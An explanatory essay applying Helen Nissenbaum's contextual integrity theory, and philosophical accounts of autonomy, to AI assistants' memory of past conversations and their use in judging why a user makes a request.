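# Contextual integrity and the use of remembered conversations to judge why a user is asking

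## How assistants remember earlier conversations

Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of personal information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the social setting it belongs to. For example, a doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now carry what a user said in one conversation into later ones, which gives the theory a new kind of case. An assistant can use an old disclosure (something the user told it about themselves or someone else) to judge where a new request comes from, such as the user's own wish or pressure from another person.

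Suppose a user named Dana asks an assistant in March to help her word an apology, and mentions that her partner gets angry when she works late. In June she opens a new chat and asks for a resignation letter without giving a reason. The assistant could use the March remark to ask whether resigning is her own idea. That question might help her if her partner is pushing her out of her job. But if she has found a better job, the assistant has turned a passing comment about her home life into a suspicion, which also involves a partner who never used the assistant.

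The answer depends partly on what the software kept from March, in what form, and what Dana could have seen or removed since then.

### From one chat to the next

A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. It bases each reply on its training and on the text it is given, which engineers call the context or the prompt. Assistant memory is software outside the model that adds older material to that text. In a tutorial for users, Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes information "quietly inserted into context before the user's message".

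The first step is to store information from the conversation. In some systems, the model does this while answering, by calling a tool that saves a short statement about the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced ChatGPT's stored entries to such a tool, named "bio", which adds, updates and deletes them. In other systems, a background process later summarizes many chats together. Dana's March chat might produce a note that her partner dislikes her late hours, a note that she was working on an apology, or no note at all.

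The company then keeps the note, usually apart from the transcript of the chat that produced it. When a new chat begins, the software either places notes in the prompt or lets the model fetch what seems relevant. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's history for every response.

The old material then becomes more text for the model to work from, and the answer need not mention it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may also include remembered details in its web searches. In Dana's case, the effect could be a letter with a softer tone that leaves open the possibility of coming back. She would probably take it for an ordinary draft. She would know for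 certain that the March remark had played a part only if the assistant asked her outright about her partner.

Products combine several designs, which differ in how much of a remark they preserve. Saved entries are short, separate statements that a user can usually read and delete one at a time. A running summary is a text that the system keeps rewriting as new chats come in, so a single remark may be reduced to a general line about tension at home. Search over past chats requires no notes, because the model queries the old transcripts when needed. The software developer Simon Willison found that an earlier version of Claude's memory worked entirely this way, with one tool for searching conversations, another for fetching recent ones, and no stored profile of the user. Search can return Dana's own words along with the apology that surrounded them, whereas an entry or a summary keeps a conclusion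 and leaves out what prompted it. Project memory restricts what the system remembers from a folder of related chats to conversations in that folder.

### How ChatGPT's memory grew

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory with a small share of users in February 2024. By September of that year, OpenAI had extended it to free and paying users. ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which it added to when users asked it to remember something or when it picked up details by itself. From September, it told users when it had updated the list. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 system, compares the early version to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

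On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations in addition to the saved list. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first. Free users received a lighter version in June 2025, with only short-term continuity between chats. The change relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which goes through the chat history and curates memories without being asked. After April 2025, a remark like Dana's could carry over even if ChatGPT had not written an entry about it, which the 2024 design required.

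The rebuilt system of June 2026 is based on dreaming, which had previously supplemented the list. OpenAI released it first to Plus and Pro users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free users over the following weeks. The company had cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold. The new system also revises memories as time passes. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that they went. This works well for a trip because it has an end date, but it is less clear what would prompt the system to revise a note about a partner's temper if Dana never mentions it again.

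OpenAI says it judges memory by whether the assistant carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. The second of these comes closest to a norm about when a memory *should* be used, because it covers instructions such as not to bring up a certain person again. But the user has to object first, so Dana would have had to foresee in March that the remark might come up again.

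### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini today

ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user has written), files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, with some variation by plan and region. OpenAI shows users a memory summary, which it describes as a high-level view that may leave out details. Users can switch back to the older list of individual entries where the option is available. If a project uses project-only memory, ChatGPT cannot refer to outside conversations in the project's chats, or to the project's chats in outside conversations.

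Anthropic rebuilt Claude's memory in August 2026. The older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that the new version writes to a set of topics while the user is chatting, so a deadline changed in one conversation is already up to date in the next. Memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for Team and Enterprise accounts. Each project has its own memory. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these searches appear as steps in the conversation, with citations that link to the original chats.

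By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Claude never stores certain information, including criminal history and immigration status. Probably nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the default would exclude Dana's remark. Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects ends with "other similar areas", which might include trouble at home, but its list of ordinary things Claude remembers includes the people in a user's life.

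The August rebuild also joined Claude's chat memory to that of Cowork, a tool for delegating longer tasks. When Cowork runs in the cloud, it can use what Claude remembers from chat. In Anthropic's example, Cowork can draft an update for the user's manager because the manager's identity is already in its memory. That memory could also include what Dana said about her partner.

Google added this feature somewhat later. Its August 2025 launch post, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, said that personalisation from past chats would be on by default. Free users outside Europe began to get the feature in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported, and by June it also worked in voice conversations (9to5Google, *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, 2026). Users can view and manage a memory summary. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*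 (2026) lists "chat summaries, and personalized insights" as content that Gemini generates. A feature called Personal Intelligence lets eligible users add their Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history to what Gemini draws on. Google says this can give Gemini insights about the user's relationships and the people around them.

### What the stored entries contain

Company help pages explain what a memory system may store, but evidence of what has actually been stored comes mainly from Dash and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT users to request their own data under European data-protection law and donate it. Of the 80 people who did so, 65 had at least one memory entry. Together they had 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations.

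Only 84 of those entries, or 4%, followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. This doesn't fit OpenAI's April 2025 update, which described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember", though the original announcement had said that ChatGPT could also pick up details itself. The 4% may be a little low, because the researchers looked for trigger words and the ones they list ("remember", "store", "forget" and so on) are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the true share were double, ChatGPT would still have created 92% of the entries unprompted.

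Dash and colleagues found personal data, in the legal sense, in 28% of the entries, and data from the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health, in 7%. Among the participants, 35% had something about their health in memory, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless asked. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the entries and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

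The model was more dependable (93% agreement) at spotting psychological content, which appeared in 52% of entries. Nearly three-quarters of these psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal, however ordinary. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries were intimate, such as one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they were short of money and could not easily reach their doctors. This second entry explains why the person was asking, which is the kind of information an assistant would need to judge a later request.

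The headline figure, that 84% of entries were grounded in what users had said, is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries. For the latest message alone, the figure was 47%. In a more informative check, a language model rated whether each entry followed from the conversations. It classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana and got an entry saying they liked Nirvana. That inference matters little, but a similar step from "my partner gets angry when I work late" to a note about a controlling relationship would be far more serious, and Dana might never see it happen.

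The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Nearly three-quarters were men, almost all lived in the United States or Europe, and each had to have had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, so they were heavier users than most. The study covers only saved memories and predates the June 2026 system. The researchers also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and ran them on users' messages generally, including the many that had produced no entry. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, which hints at what a broader system might pick up.

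### What users can see, switch off and delete

The companies give users a fair amount of control, though settings with the same name often work differently from one product to another. The following describes what the settings do; whether leaving them unchanged amounts to consent is a separate question.

Turning off memory in ChatGPT does not delete past chats, and the system may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Some users also have a separate setting for chat history. Turning it off schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days but does not delete saved memories. No personalisation setting disables OpenAI's limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. In Claude, pausing memory keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them, and chats held during the pause are not added to memory even after the user resumes.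 Resetting memory permanently deletes all memories, including those for projects. Claude's search over old chats is a separate setting, so a user who wants Claude to start fresh has to turn off both memory and search.

Gemini users can turn off personalisation for a single chat, but Google still saves that chat and Gemini can use it to personalise others. If users turn off the broader Keep Activity setting, Google stops saving chats to their activity record but still keeps each one for up to 72 hours.

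Claude's memory is the easiest to view because, according to Anthropic, everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics that users can read, edit or delete. Users can also edit ChatGPT's summary, but it may omit details, so Dana could find nothing in it about her partner and still not know whether ChatGPT would use the remark. The command "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to an item but doesn't delete its source. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Gemini usually adds a label when it has used information that the user asked it to save, but Google acknowledges in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label is sometimes wrong.

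All three products have a mode for conversations that are meant to stay out of memory. If Dana had written her apology in one of these modes, the remark would not have become a memory for June. The modes differ in what they can draw from existing memory. OpenAI's temporary chats did not use memory at all when they were introduced. Users now choose before starting a temporary chat whether it may use existing memories, and they cannot change that choice during the chat. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which memory can then use. Claude's incognito chats stay out of memory, history and search, but on Team and Enterprise accounts the organisation's owners can still export them. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours.

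Most people would probably try deleting the old chat first, and the products differ most in what that does. In ChatGPT, deleting the March chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove the information, Dana has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

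Deleting a Gemini chat also removes it from the user's activity record. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect any app that does. By default, Google deletes activity after 18 months, but if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

Deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's daily summary, but Claude now keeps memories after the original chats are deleted, until the user deletes them individually. If Dana deletes only the March chat, any note about her partner stays, but the record of what she said is gone.

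## What contextual integrity says about privacy

Dana has some control over the note about her partner because she can edit or delete it. Under Nissenbaum's theory, that control does not determine whether the assistant may use the note in June, even if all the product's settings work as the company describes.

Nissenbaum first developed the theory to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Street cameras and shopper cards record things that other people could have seen anyway, so theories that protect secrets and private places don't easily explain why anyone should object. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each social setting has norms about what information people may gather and how they may pass it on, and that surveillance breaks these norms. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", separate areas of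 social life with their own rules of fairness. Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) turned the argument into a step-by-step method. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) restated the theory as four theses, each building on the one before.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum chose "flow" as a neutral word for information passing from one party to another, because "share" and "collect" carry assumptions about who is doing what to whom. She does not think flow is wrong in itself or that it should be stopped by default.

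Suppose Omar tells his doctor about symptoms of an infectious disease, and she consults a specialist and then reports the disease to health officials against his wishes. On Nissenbaum's account, all three flows of information can be appropriate, because patients expect doctors to consult specialists and reporting certain diseases serves the purposes of health care. Selling Omar's records to a marketing company would violate his privacy, and his signature on a front-desk form would not necessarily make the sale acceptable. If privacy is secrecy, Omar loses some by telling his doctor and more when she consults the specialist. If privacy is control, he loses none through the steps he agrees to, but the report to health officials violates his privacy.

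In extracts from her 2010 book collected by Internet2, an American university technology consortium, Helen Nissenbaum describes the right to privacy in terms of a world where "our expectations about the flow of personal information are, for the most part, met". She also ties those expectations to the principles that organise social life, so they need moral backing as well as habit.

Because Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, she rejects the familiar talk of trading it for security or convenience. A useful exchange that fits the norms does not reduce privacy, though nearly every useful exchange would if privacy meant stopping information.

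Not everyone who works with the theory accepts this. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk by Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan, who argued that privacy disputes often are about whether information should flow or stop. She suggested admitting that privacy works as a constraint and that other goods sometimes outweigh it. On her view, Omar's doctor takes away some of his privacy, with good reason. Nissenbaum and Wushanley could both let the doctor make the report, so their disagreement is partly over words. But it would affect what an assistant owes Dana if it used her remark for a good purpose, because on Wushanley's view Dana would still have lost some privacy.

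### Contexts and their norms

The second thesis is that a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not go against them. A context is a distinct area of social life, such as health care, education, work or friendship. Each has its own roles (doctor, patient), activities (examinations, blood tests) and norms, as well as purposes that explain the rest. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she had earlier put too little weight on purposes, which she now takes to define a context.

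Informational norms can be unwritten, and they vary between cultures and over time. They are detailed in a court of law and few at a party. People often notice a norm only when somebody breaks it. Nissenbaum's examples include people's anger when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage, and the habit of not asking coworkers what they earn. Other norms require information to flow, as when landlords expect tenants to give details of their finances.

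Contextual integrity differs from the dominant approach online, in which a company describes its practices and lets people accept or refuse them. Consent still matters on Nissenbaum's account, but it can't make every practice acceptable. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) compares website terms with the consent forms that patients sign before surgery. Patients rarely understand the details of those forms either, but they sign because they trust the training, certification and oversight behind the doctor. Websites have far fewer of these safeguards.

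### The five parameters of a norm

According to the third thesis, a complete informational norm has to specify five parameters, which Nissenbaum lists as the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). When Omar describes his symptoms to his doctor, he is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the symptoms are the information type, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. If the doctor repeats the symptoms to Omar's employer, the subject and information type stay the same, but Omar would have good reason to resent the flow.

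Contextual integrity considers the roles of senders, recipients and subjects, because knowing who they are is not enough to tell which norms apply. A manager who is also an employee's friend may hear about the employee's divorce as a friend, and the norms of friendship then apply to what she heard.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, although most people know several examples. Information can pass in confidence, with consent, under legal compulsion, because someone needs it, or for money. In her essay *Privacy in Context*, which shares its title with her book, Nissenbaum points out that control by the subject is only one of many such principles. Another is reciprocity, which holds between friends who confide in each other but not between a patient and a doctor. A missing principle can explain an objection that otherwise looks confused. For example, people may object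 to street cameras even though, as the cameras' defenders say, passers-by could see the same things, because they can see the passers-by but not whoever is watching through the camera.

This parameter can also specify a purpose. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sends medical data to a doctor "for a medical check up". The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and she has grown more sympathetic to the idea.

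An analyst has to specify all five parameters because people fill in any missing ones for themselves. In surveys, Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found that different people interpret a description differently when it lacks some of the parameters. Nissenbaum allows an analyst to leave a parameter unstated when the setting makes it clear. In a hospital records system, for example, the subject is usually the patient. With a general assistant, the setting makes few of the parameters clear. Even the subject may be someone who has never used the assistant, such as Dana's partner.

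### From a departure to a verdict

Under the fourth thesis, the norms themselves can be judged on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context. Under the first three theses alone, every new practice that broke an old norm would be wrong, and there would be no basis for objecting to old norms that were unjust.

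In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, their guide to the method, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out the assessment in a fixed order. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow with the five parameters, finds the norms that apply, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, the result is a prima facie breach, which means that the practice is presumed wrong unless closer examination shows otherwise. If no norm covers the flow, the result is a lacuna, or gap. After a breach or a gap, the analyst moves on to the evaluation.

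When a new practice breaches a settled norm, the evaluation begins with a presumption in favour of the norm. According to the extracts Internet2 collected from the 2010 book, a defender of the practice can overcome this presumption by showing that the practice is morally better. Nissenbaum's reason for the presumption is that a settled norm usually reflects a compromise between many people's interests, worked out over a long time. She concedes that many norms may survive because they suit the powerful, and hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation will expose such norms. But an analyst who follows the guide stops as soon as a flow conforms, so a flow that fits an unjust norm could pass unexamined unless somebody had already challenged the norm.

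The evaluation compares the old practice with the new one on all three grounds, and the last is the most distinctive. In an ordinary privacy debate about Omar's case, people would weigh his interest in avoiding embarrassment or discrimination against, say, an employer's interest in hiring healthy people. Nissenbaum also considers what happens to health care if patients stop trusting it. They may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors or stay away, and with an infectious disease other people then suffer as well. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of medicine as well as the patient, while giving an employer Omar's records serves no medical purpose.

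The same reasoning can go against the patient. A duty to report certain diseases is a prima facie breach because it departs from strict confidentiality. It survives the evaluation because it helps to prevent illness, which is one of the purposes of health care. In the book, Nissenbaum distinguishes this argument from a general trade-off of patients' interests against everyone else's. To defend looking back at old disclosures in the same way, an assistant's maker would therefore need to name the purpose it serves in the context where the user spoke, and a benefit unrelated to that context would not be enough.

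### Dana's remark in March and June

In June, Dana tells the assistant that she wants to resign and asks it to write her letter. She is both the subject and the sender, the assistant is the recipient, the information is her plan to leave, and she shares it to get the letter written. Nobody would object to that flow. The disputed flow begins when the memory software gives the model her March remark and the model uses it to consider why she wants to leave.

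| Parameter | March: Dana makes the remark | June: the remark comes back | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana and her partner | Dana and her partner | Nothing |
| Sender | Dana | The company's memory software | Changed, if the return of the remark counts as a flow at all |
| Recipient | The assistant, as a helper with an apology | The assistant, as a helper with a resignation letter and a judge of her reasons | Disputed: same product, arguably a new role |
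| Information type | A detail of life at home | The same detail, now a possible sign of pressure | Disputed |
| Transmission principle | Dana volunteers it, to get the apology right | The software supplies it without a request from her, to judge why she is resigning | Changed if the March terms covered only the apology; disputed because nobody stated any terms |

Most of the dispute is about the transmission principle. Dana may have wanted the assistant to use her remark only for the apology, or she may have been happy for it to remember the remark from then on, as she would be with a friend. She very likely had no view on this.

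The position of Dana's partner is easier to overlook. People often talk to friends about their partners, and few would say that Dana broke a norm in March. But the partner, who appeared in March as someone whose annoyance made an apology harder to word, appears in June as someone who may be pushing her out of a job, and has no chance to answer.

Whether the June use breaches a norm or falls where no norm exists yet affects who has to justify their position. If there is a settled norm that people who help with a piece of writing use what they learn only for that piece, the June use is a prima facie breach, and anyone who defends it has to show that it is better than the norm it breaks. If no norm yet covers software that remembers, there is no settled practice to presume in favour of, and Dana's objection has to succeed on its merits like any other argument. A company defending a memory feature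 therefore has good reason to prefer the second description.

### Which context an assistant belongs to

Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing what context Dana was in, which is the hardest part of applying the theory. In one day, a person may ask an assistant about a rash, a difficult colleague, a birthday message and a pair of shoes. Each request belongs to a context with its own norms, but the same assistant receives them all.

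Nissenbaum addressed a similar problem with the internet in 2011. She argued that the norms of banking should still apply when a customer banks through a website, because "online" is not a context with one set of rules. By that reasoning, the norms for an assistant depend on what the user is doing with it. Dana's apology belonged to her life at home and her resignation belongs to work, so her remark has moved from one context to the other even though it never left the company's computers.

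Nissenbaum objected to much the same thing when conglomerates pooled data from their different businesses. She wanted companies to separate their data by social context instead of by ownership. Project memory partly does this, but only for users who sort their chats into projects. Anthropic moved away from this separation when it decided to combine Claude's chat memory with Cowork's.

For services with no obvious counterpart, she recommended looking for something with the same function or purpose, even if using it feels different. Searching the web resembles research in a library, so she argued for keeping search histories strictly confidential and perhaps deleting them promptly, as many public libraries do with their own records.

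For an assistant, the answer depends largely on which human role we compare it to. A close friend who had helped with the apology might well ask in June whether leaving was Dana's own idea, and Dana might be hurt if the friend didn't. She would be astonished if a clerk paid to type both letters asked the same thing. A careers adviser could ask, but would have professional duties about how to use her reply.

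A company selling memory would find it most attractive to compare its assistant to a friend, but Nissenbaum points out that friends learn about each other. Dana's assistant learns about her and has nothing personal to tell her in return. Comparing it to a clerk doesn't work well either, because many people go to assistants for advice as well as typing. Nissenbaum noted that a business that calls its website a bank or a university invites people to judge it by the norms of banks or universities. The word "assistant" gives much less guidance about which norms apply, since almost every context has assistants in it.

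AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make it harder to tell who the actors are. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that participants at the 2026 symposium said the word "agent" can hide whose interests the software serves and where the data goes. Dana's recipient is both a helper and a company with its own reasons for wanting her to use the product, though she may think of it only as a helper.

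### How work on language models has applied the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine works from 2023 and 2024 that apply contextual integrity to language models, five on chatbots and four on agents, against the theory's four theses. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow in Nissenbaum's sense. None used real norms as its standard, evaluated whether the norms were legitimate, or mentioned the method for doing so.

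They found that works using the new vocabulary still relied on older ideas of privacy. Some measured how often a model leaked "private" information, which treats privacy as secrecy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built an agent that could see only the data relevant to its task. This is data minimisation, the principle of using no more data than a purpose needs. Most of the nine works also treated context as the details of one task, such as planning a trip, and left out the roles and purposes of the wider social setting.

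The researchers often used laws or opinions in place of norms. Three of the works relied on statutes and policies such as HIPAA, the American law on health data. But taking a stranger's photograph on a train can be legal and still violate their privacy. Others relied on people's judgments of what was appropriate. One used eight annotators, and in another some of the authors did the rating. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept such surveys as a starting point, but preferences can conflict with a legitimate norm. Omar, for example, may think it wrong for his doctor to report his disease even if the norm that permits it is legitimate.

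Dana's case suggests that the complaint is about more than definitions. In June, the assistant would pass a test for leaks because it reveals the remark only to Dana, who made it. It might also pass a test that restricts an agent to relevant data, since pressure from a partner is relevant to whether someone should resign. Dana could still object that she offered the remark for a different purpose.

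The critics also doubt some of the measurements, because a language model asked whether a flow is appropriate may change its answer when the question is paraphrased or the answer options are reordered. None of the nine works controlled for the order of the options. This sensitivity would matter a lot if a company let the model decide when an old disclosure was fair to use.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the nine works. They say engineers may use the five parameters to check legal compliance or study preferences, provided they don't claim to be measuring privacy as the theory defines it. Their own remedy is for researchers, governments and industry to deliberate about which norms should hold. That process is slow, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already retain information from past conversations.

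### Practices without a precursor

In 2011 Nissenbaum suggested that, where no analogue fits, we start from ends, purposes and values and work back to the norms that would support them. Her example was a politician's website where citizens can reply to what they read. No existing rule covered the digital traces visitors leave there. The campaign would like to collect them, but frank political discussion needs freedom, and people who expect monitoring become guarded. So the purpose of the site counts against collecting everything the technology allows.

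By 2019 Nissenbaum had found so many practices with no reasonable precursor that she no longer required analysts to start by comparing a new practice with an older one. They can map the information flow with the five parameters and then go straight to interests, values and the purposes of the context. This only partly solves the problem for assistants, because a general assistant has as many purposes as its users bring to it, rather than one main purpose like the politician's website.

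Waiting for norms to settle also has risks. At the 2026 symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty of the University of Chicago presented interviews with 19 high-school students about the software their schools require. Most were comfortable with the collection of academic data, but some of that apparent acceptance may have been compliance, because the students could not refuse. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider record a follow-up question about whether the theory describes or prescribes a norm that people are still negotiating. Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University warned at the same meeting of "context gaming", in which a company shapes users' expectations until a questionable flow of information looks normal. Memory that is on by default could have that effect unintentionally. If users have simply grown used to an assistant that brings up old remarks, their lack of surprise is weak evidence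 that they accept it.

Reasoning from the purpose of each task is probably more promising. Dana mentioned her partner because a good apology depends on such details. If people expect the assistant to treat these details as grounds for suspicion later, they will leave them out and get worse apologies, which weighs against using the remark in June. A resignation letter is meant to carry out a decision that Dana has made. If her partner made it for her, a well-written letter doesn't help her, but one remark about late hours is weak evidence of that.

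## What it takes to judge where a request comes from

How much the assistant can learn from Dana's remark depends on what it is trying to find out. In June it could judge her aim, such as a polite letter that gives proper notice; her state, such as whether she is calm or exhausted; or the origin of her wish, meaning whatever caused her to want to leave. These judgements rest on different evidence, and an assistant can get one right and another wrong, but people easily confuse them when they talk about an assistant "understanding" its user.

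### Aim, state and origin

An assistant needs some view of the user's aim to answer, and most of the evidence for that aim is in the request. Memory can fill in details, such as Dana's job title. *HabitusMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for assistants, separates the credibility of a claim about the user from its relevance to the request. A claim that a user likes gardening is equally credible whether they ask for a train ticket or ideas for the weekend, but it is relevant only to the weekend ideas. By that standard, Dana's March remark is irrelevant to typing a letter. It becomes relevant only if the assistant has already decided to work out why she wants one.

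A judgement about state concerns how the user is now. *QUMem* (2026), which describes a similar system, identifies this as the central problem of long-term personalisation, because the system must both find the relevant memories and infer from them a state that still holds at this time and in this context. If Dana was upset in March, the assistant can infer very little from that about Dana's state in June. Most judgements that someone is in acute danger are judgements about state.

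The origin of a wish lies in the past, so old disclosures are more tempting as evidence of it than as evidence of the user's current state. An assistant that notices Dana is distressed has judged her state. To conclude that she wants to resign *because* she is distressed, it also has to judge the origin of her wish, which requires some idea of whether the distress or the wish came first. She might be in tears while carrying out a decision she made a year ago, or calm and clear about her aim after her partner has spent months wearing her down.

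### Whether a wish can fail to be a person's own

Philosophers have mostly discussed where wishes come from in terms of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as governing themselves by considerations and desires that are authentically their own and not simply imposed on them. Autonomy requires both this authenticity and competence, such as the capacity for rational thought and self-control. It is also a barrier to paternalism, so if resigning is Dana's own wish, the assistant has little standing to second-guess it.

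On a structural account of autonomy, a wish is a person's own if it fits their present attitudes, however it arose. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. On this view, someone who wants coffee, wants to act on that desire rather than on a desire for tea, and orders coffee as a result is acting freely, no matter how they came to have those desires.

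Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts shows what the structure adds. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) describes a willing addict who would take the drug whether or not he approved of his craving, but who does approve of it and so makes it his own. An unwilling addict has the same craving but rejects it. If the craving makes her take the drug anyway, she may not be fully responsible for taking it.

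On a historical account, a wish is a person's own only if it was formed in the right way. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued for this with a story about a kind woman named Beth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who has trained himself to be wholeheartedly cruel. Beth wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour. It surprises her, but on reflection it fits all her values, so she endorses it and acts on it. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people find it hard to believe that she acts freely.

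Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, makes the point with psychological twins, two people whose minds are exactly alike, although one developed normally and brainwashers produced the other. If the twins differ in autonomy, only their histories can explain the difference. Frankfurt appears to reply that the twins are equally autonomous.

Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion on different grounds. He argues that when we blame people, we respond to the ill will they show us, and that Beth shows plenty of it, whoever gave it to her. This is reasonable as a claim about blame, but it has limited force for Dana's case because the assistant isn't deciding whether to blame her. Cyr's argument matters more here. Nobody controls the character they start life with, so if a lack of control over one's character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. Everyone's wishes have outside causes, so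 finding one in Dana's past doesn't settle whether her wish is autonomous until we know which outside causes undermine autonomy.

Mele and the philosopher John Christman have both tried to say which ones do. On Mele's account, as Weimer describes it, a person does not authentically hold a value if, among other things, they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental life and they are now practically unable to give it up. Those capacities include assessing and revising their own values.

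Christman's first version considered the person's attitude to how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. Second, this lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

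Mele objected that even a good history is not enough. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. Although she chose to develop the desire, she no longer controls it, so a historical theory also has to consider what the person thinks and can do now.

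Christman later changed the test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that a person lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would cause them to disavow it. His example is a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory that her devotion began with kidnapping and torture. If she would reject the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. To disavow a trait, a person has to feel alienated from it, which means experiencing it as something like an external force and wanting to be rid of it. Regret or a lack of enthusiasm isn't enough.

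### Asking the user instead of searching the record

On a structural account, then, an assistant has no reason to search the past for the cause of a request. The March remark might be evidence of what Dana now thinks about leaving, but she can say that herself. If she dreads leaving and is writing only because her partner insists, she resembles the unwilling addict, and an assistant can see the problem from her present attitudes without a theory of personal history.

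The two families of account disagree only about the case where Dana was pushed towards the wish and has come to endorse it. Even then, Mele's condition is hard to meet. A partner who sulks every time she works late puts pressure on her, but she can still think about her job and change her mind about leaving it. Bypassing her judgement would take something much closer to complete control over her life. On Mele's account, then, an assistant that found proof of ordinary pressure would not have shown that the wish was anyone's but Dana's.

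Christman's test depends on what Dana would think if she reflected on how the wish arose, and the assistant can often ask her directly. It might ask what led her to the decision and whether she is happy with how she reached it. Neither question mentions her partner or uses anything from March, and Dana knows far more about her home life than the assistant does.

But her answer has to be about the wish itself. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, points out that one might love playing the piano and hate the methods of the teacher who made it possible. Similarly, Dana could resent her partner's temper and still be glad to leave a job that kept her at the office until nine. An assistant that took her resentment as proof that the wish wasn't hers would misapply the test.

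An actual answer is also only evidence of what she would say under good conditions. Christman excludes reflection under intimidation severe enough to stop a person from considering alternatives. People can misread themselves even without intimidation. Christman cites the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who persuades himself that his love for his cousin is a friend's concern. The encyclopedia entry raises the more general worry that oppression may distort people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves.

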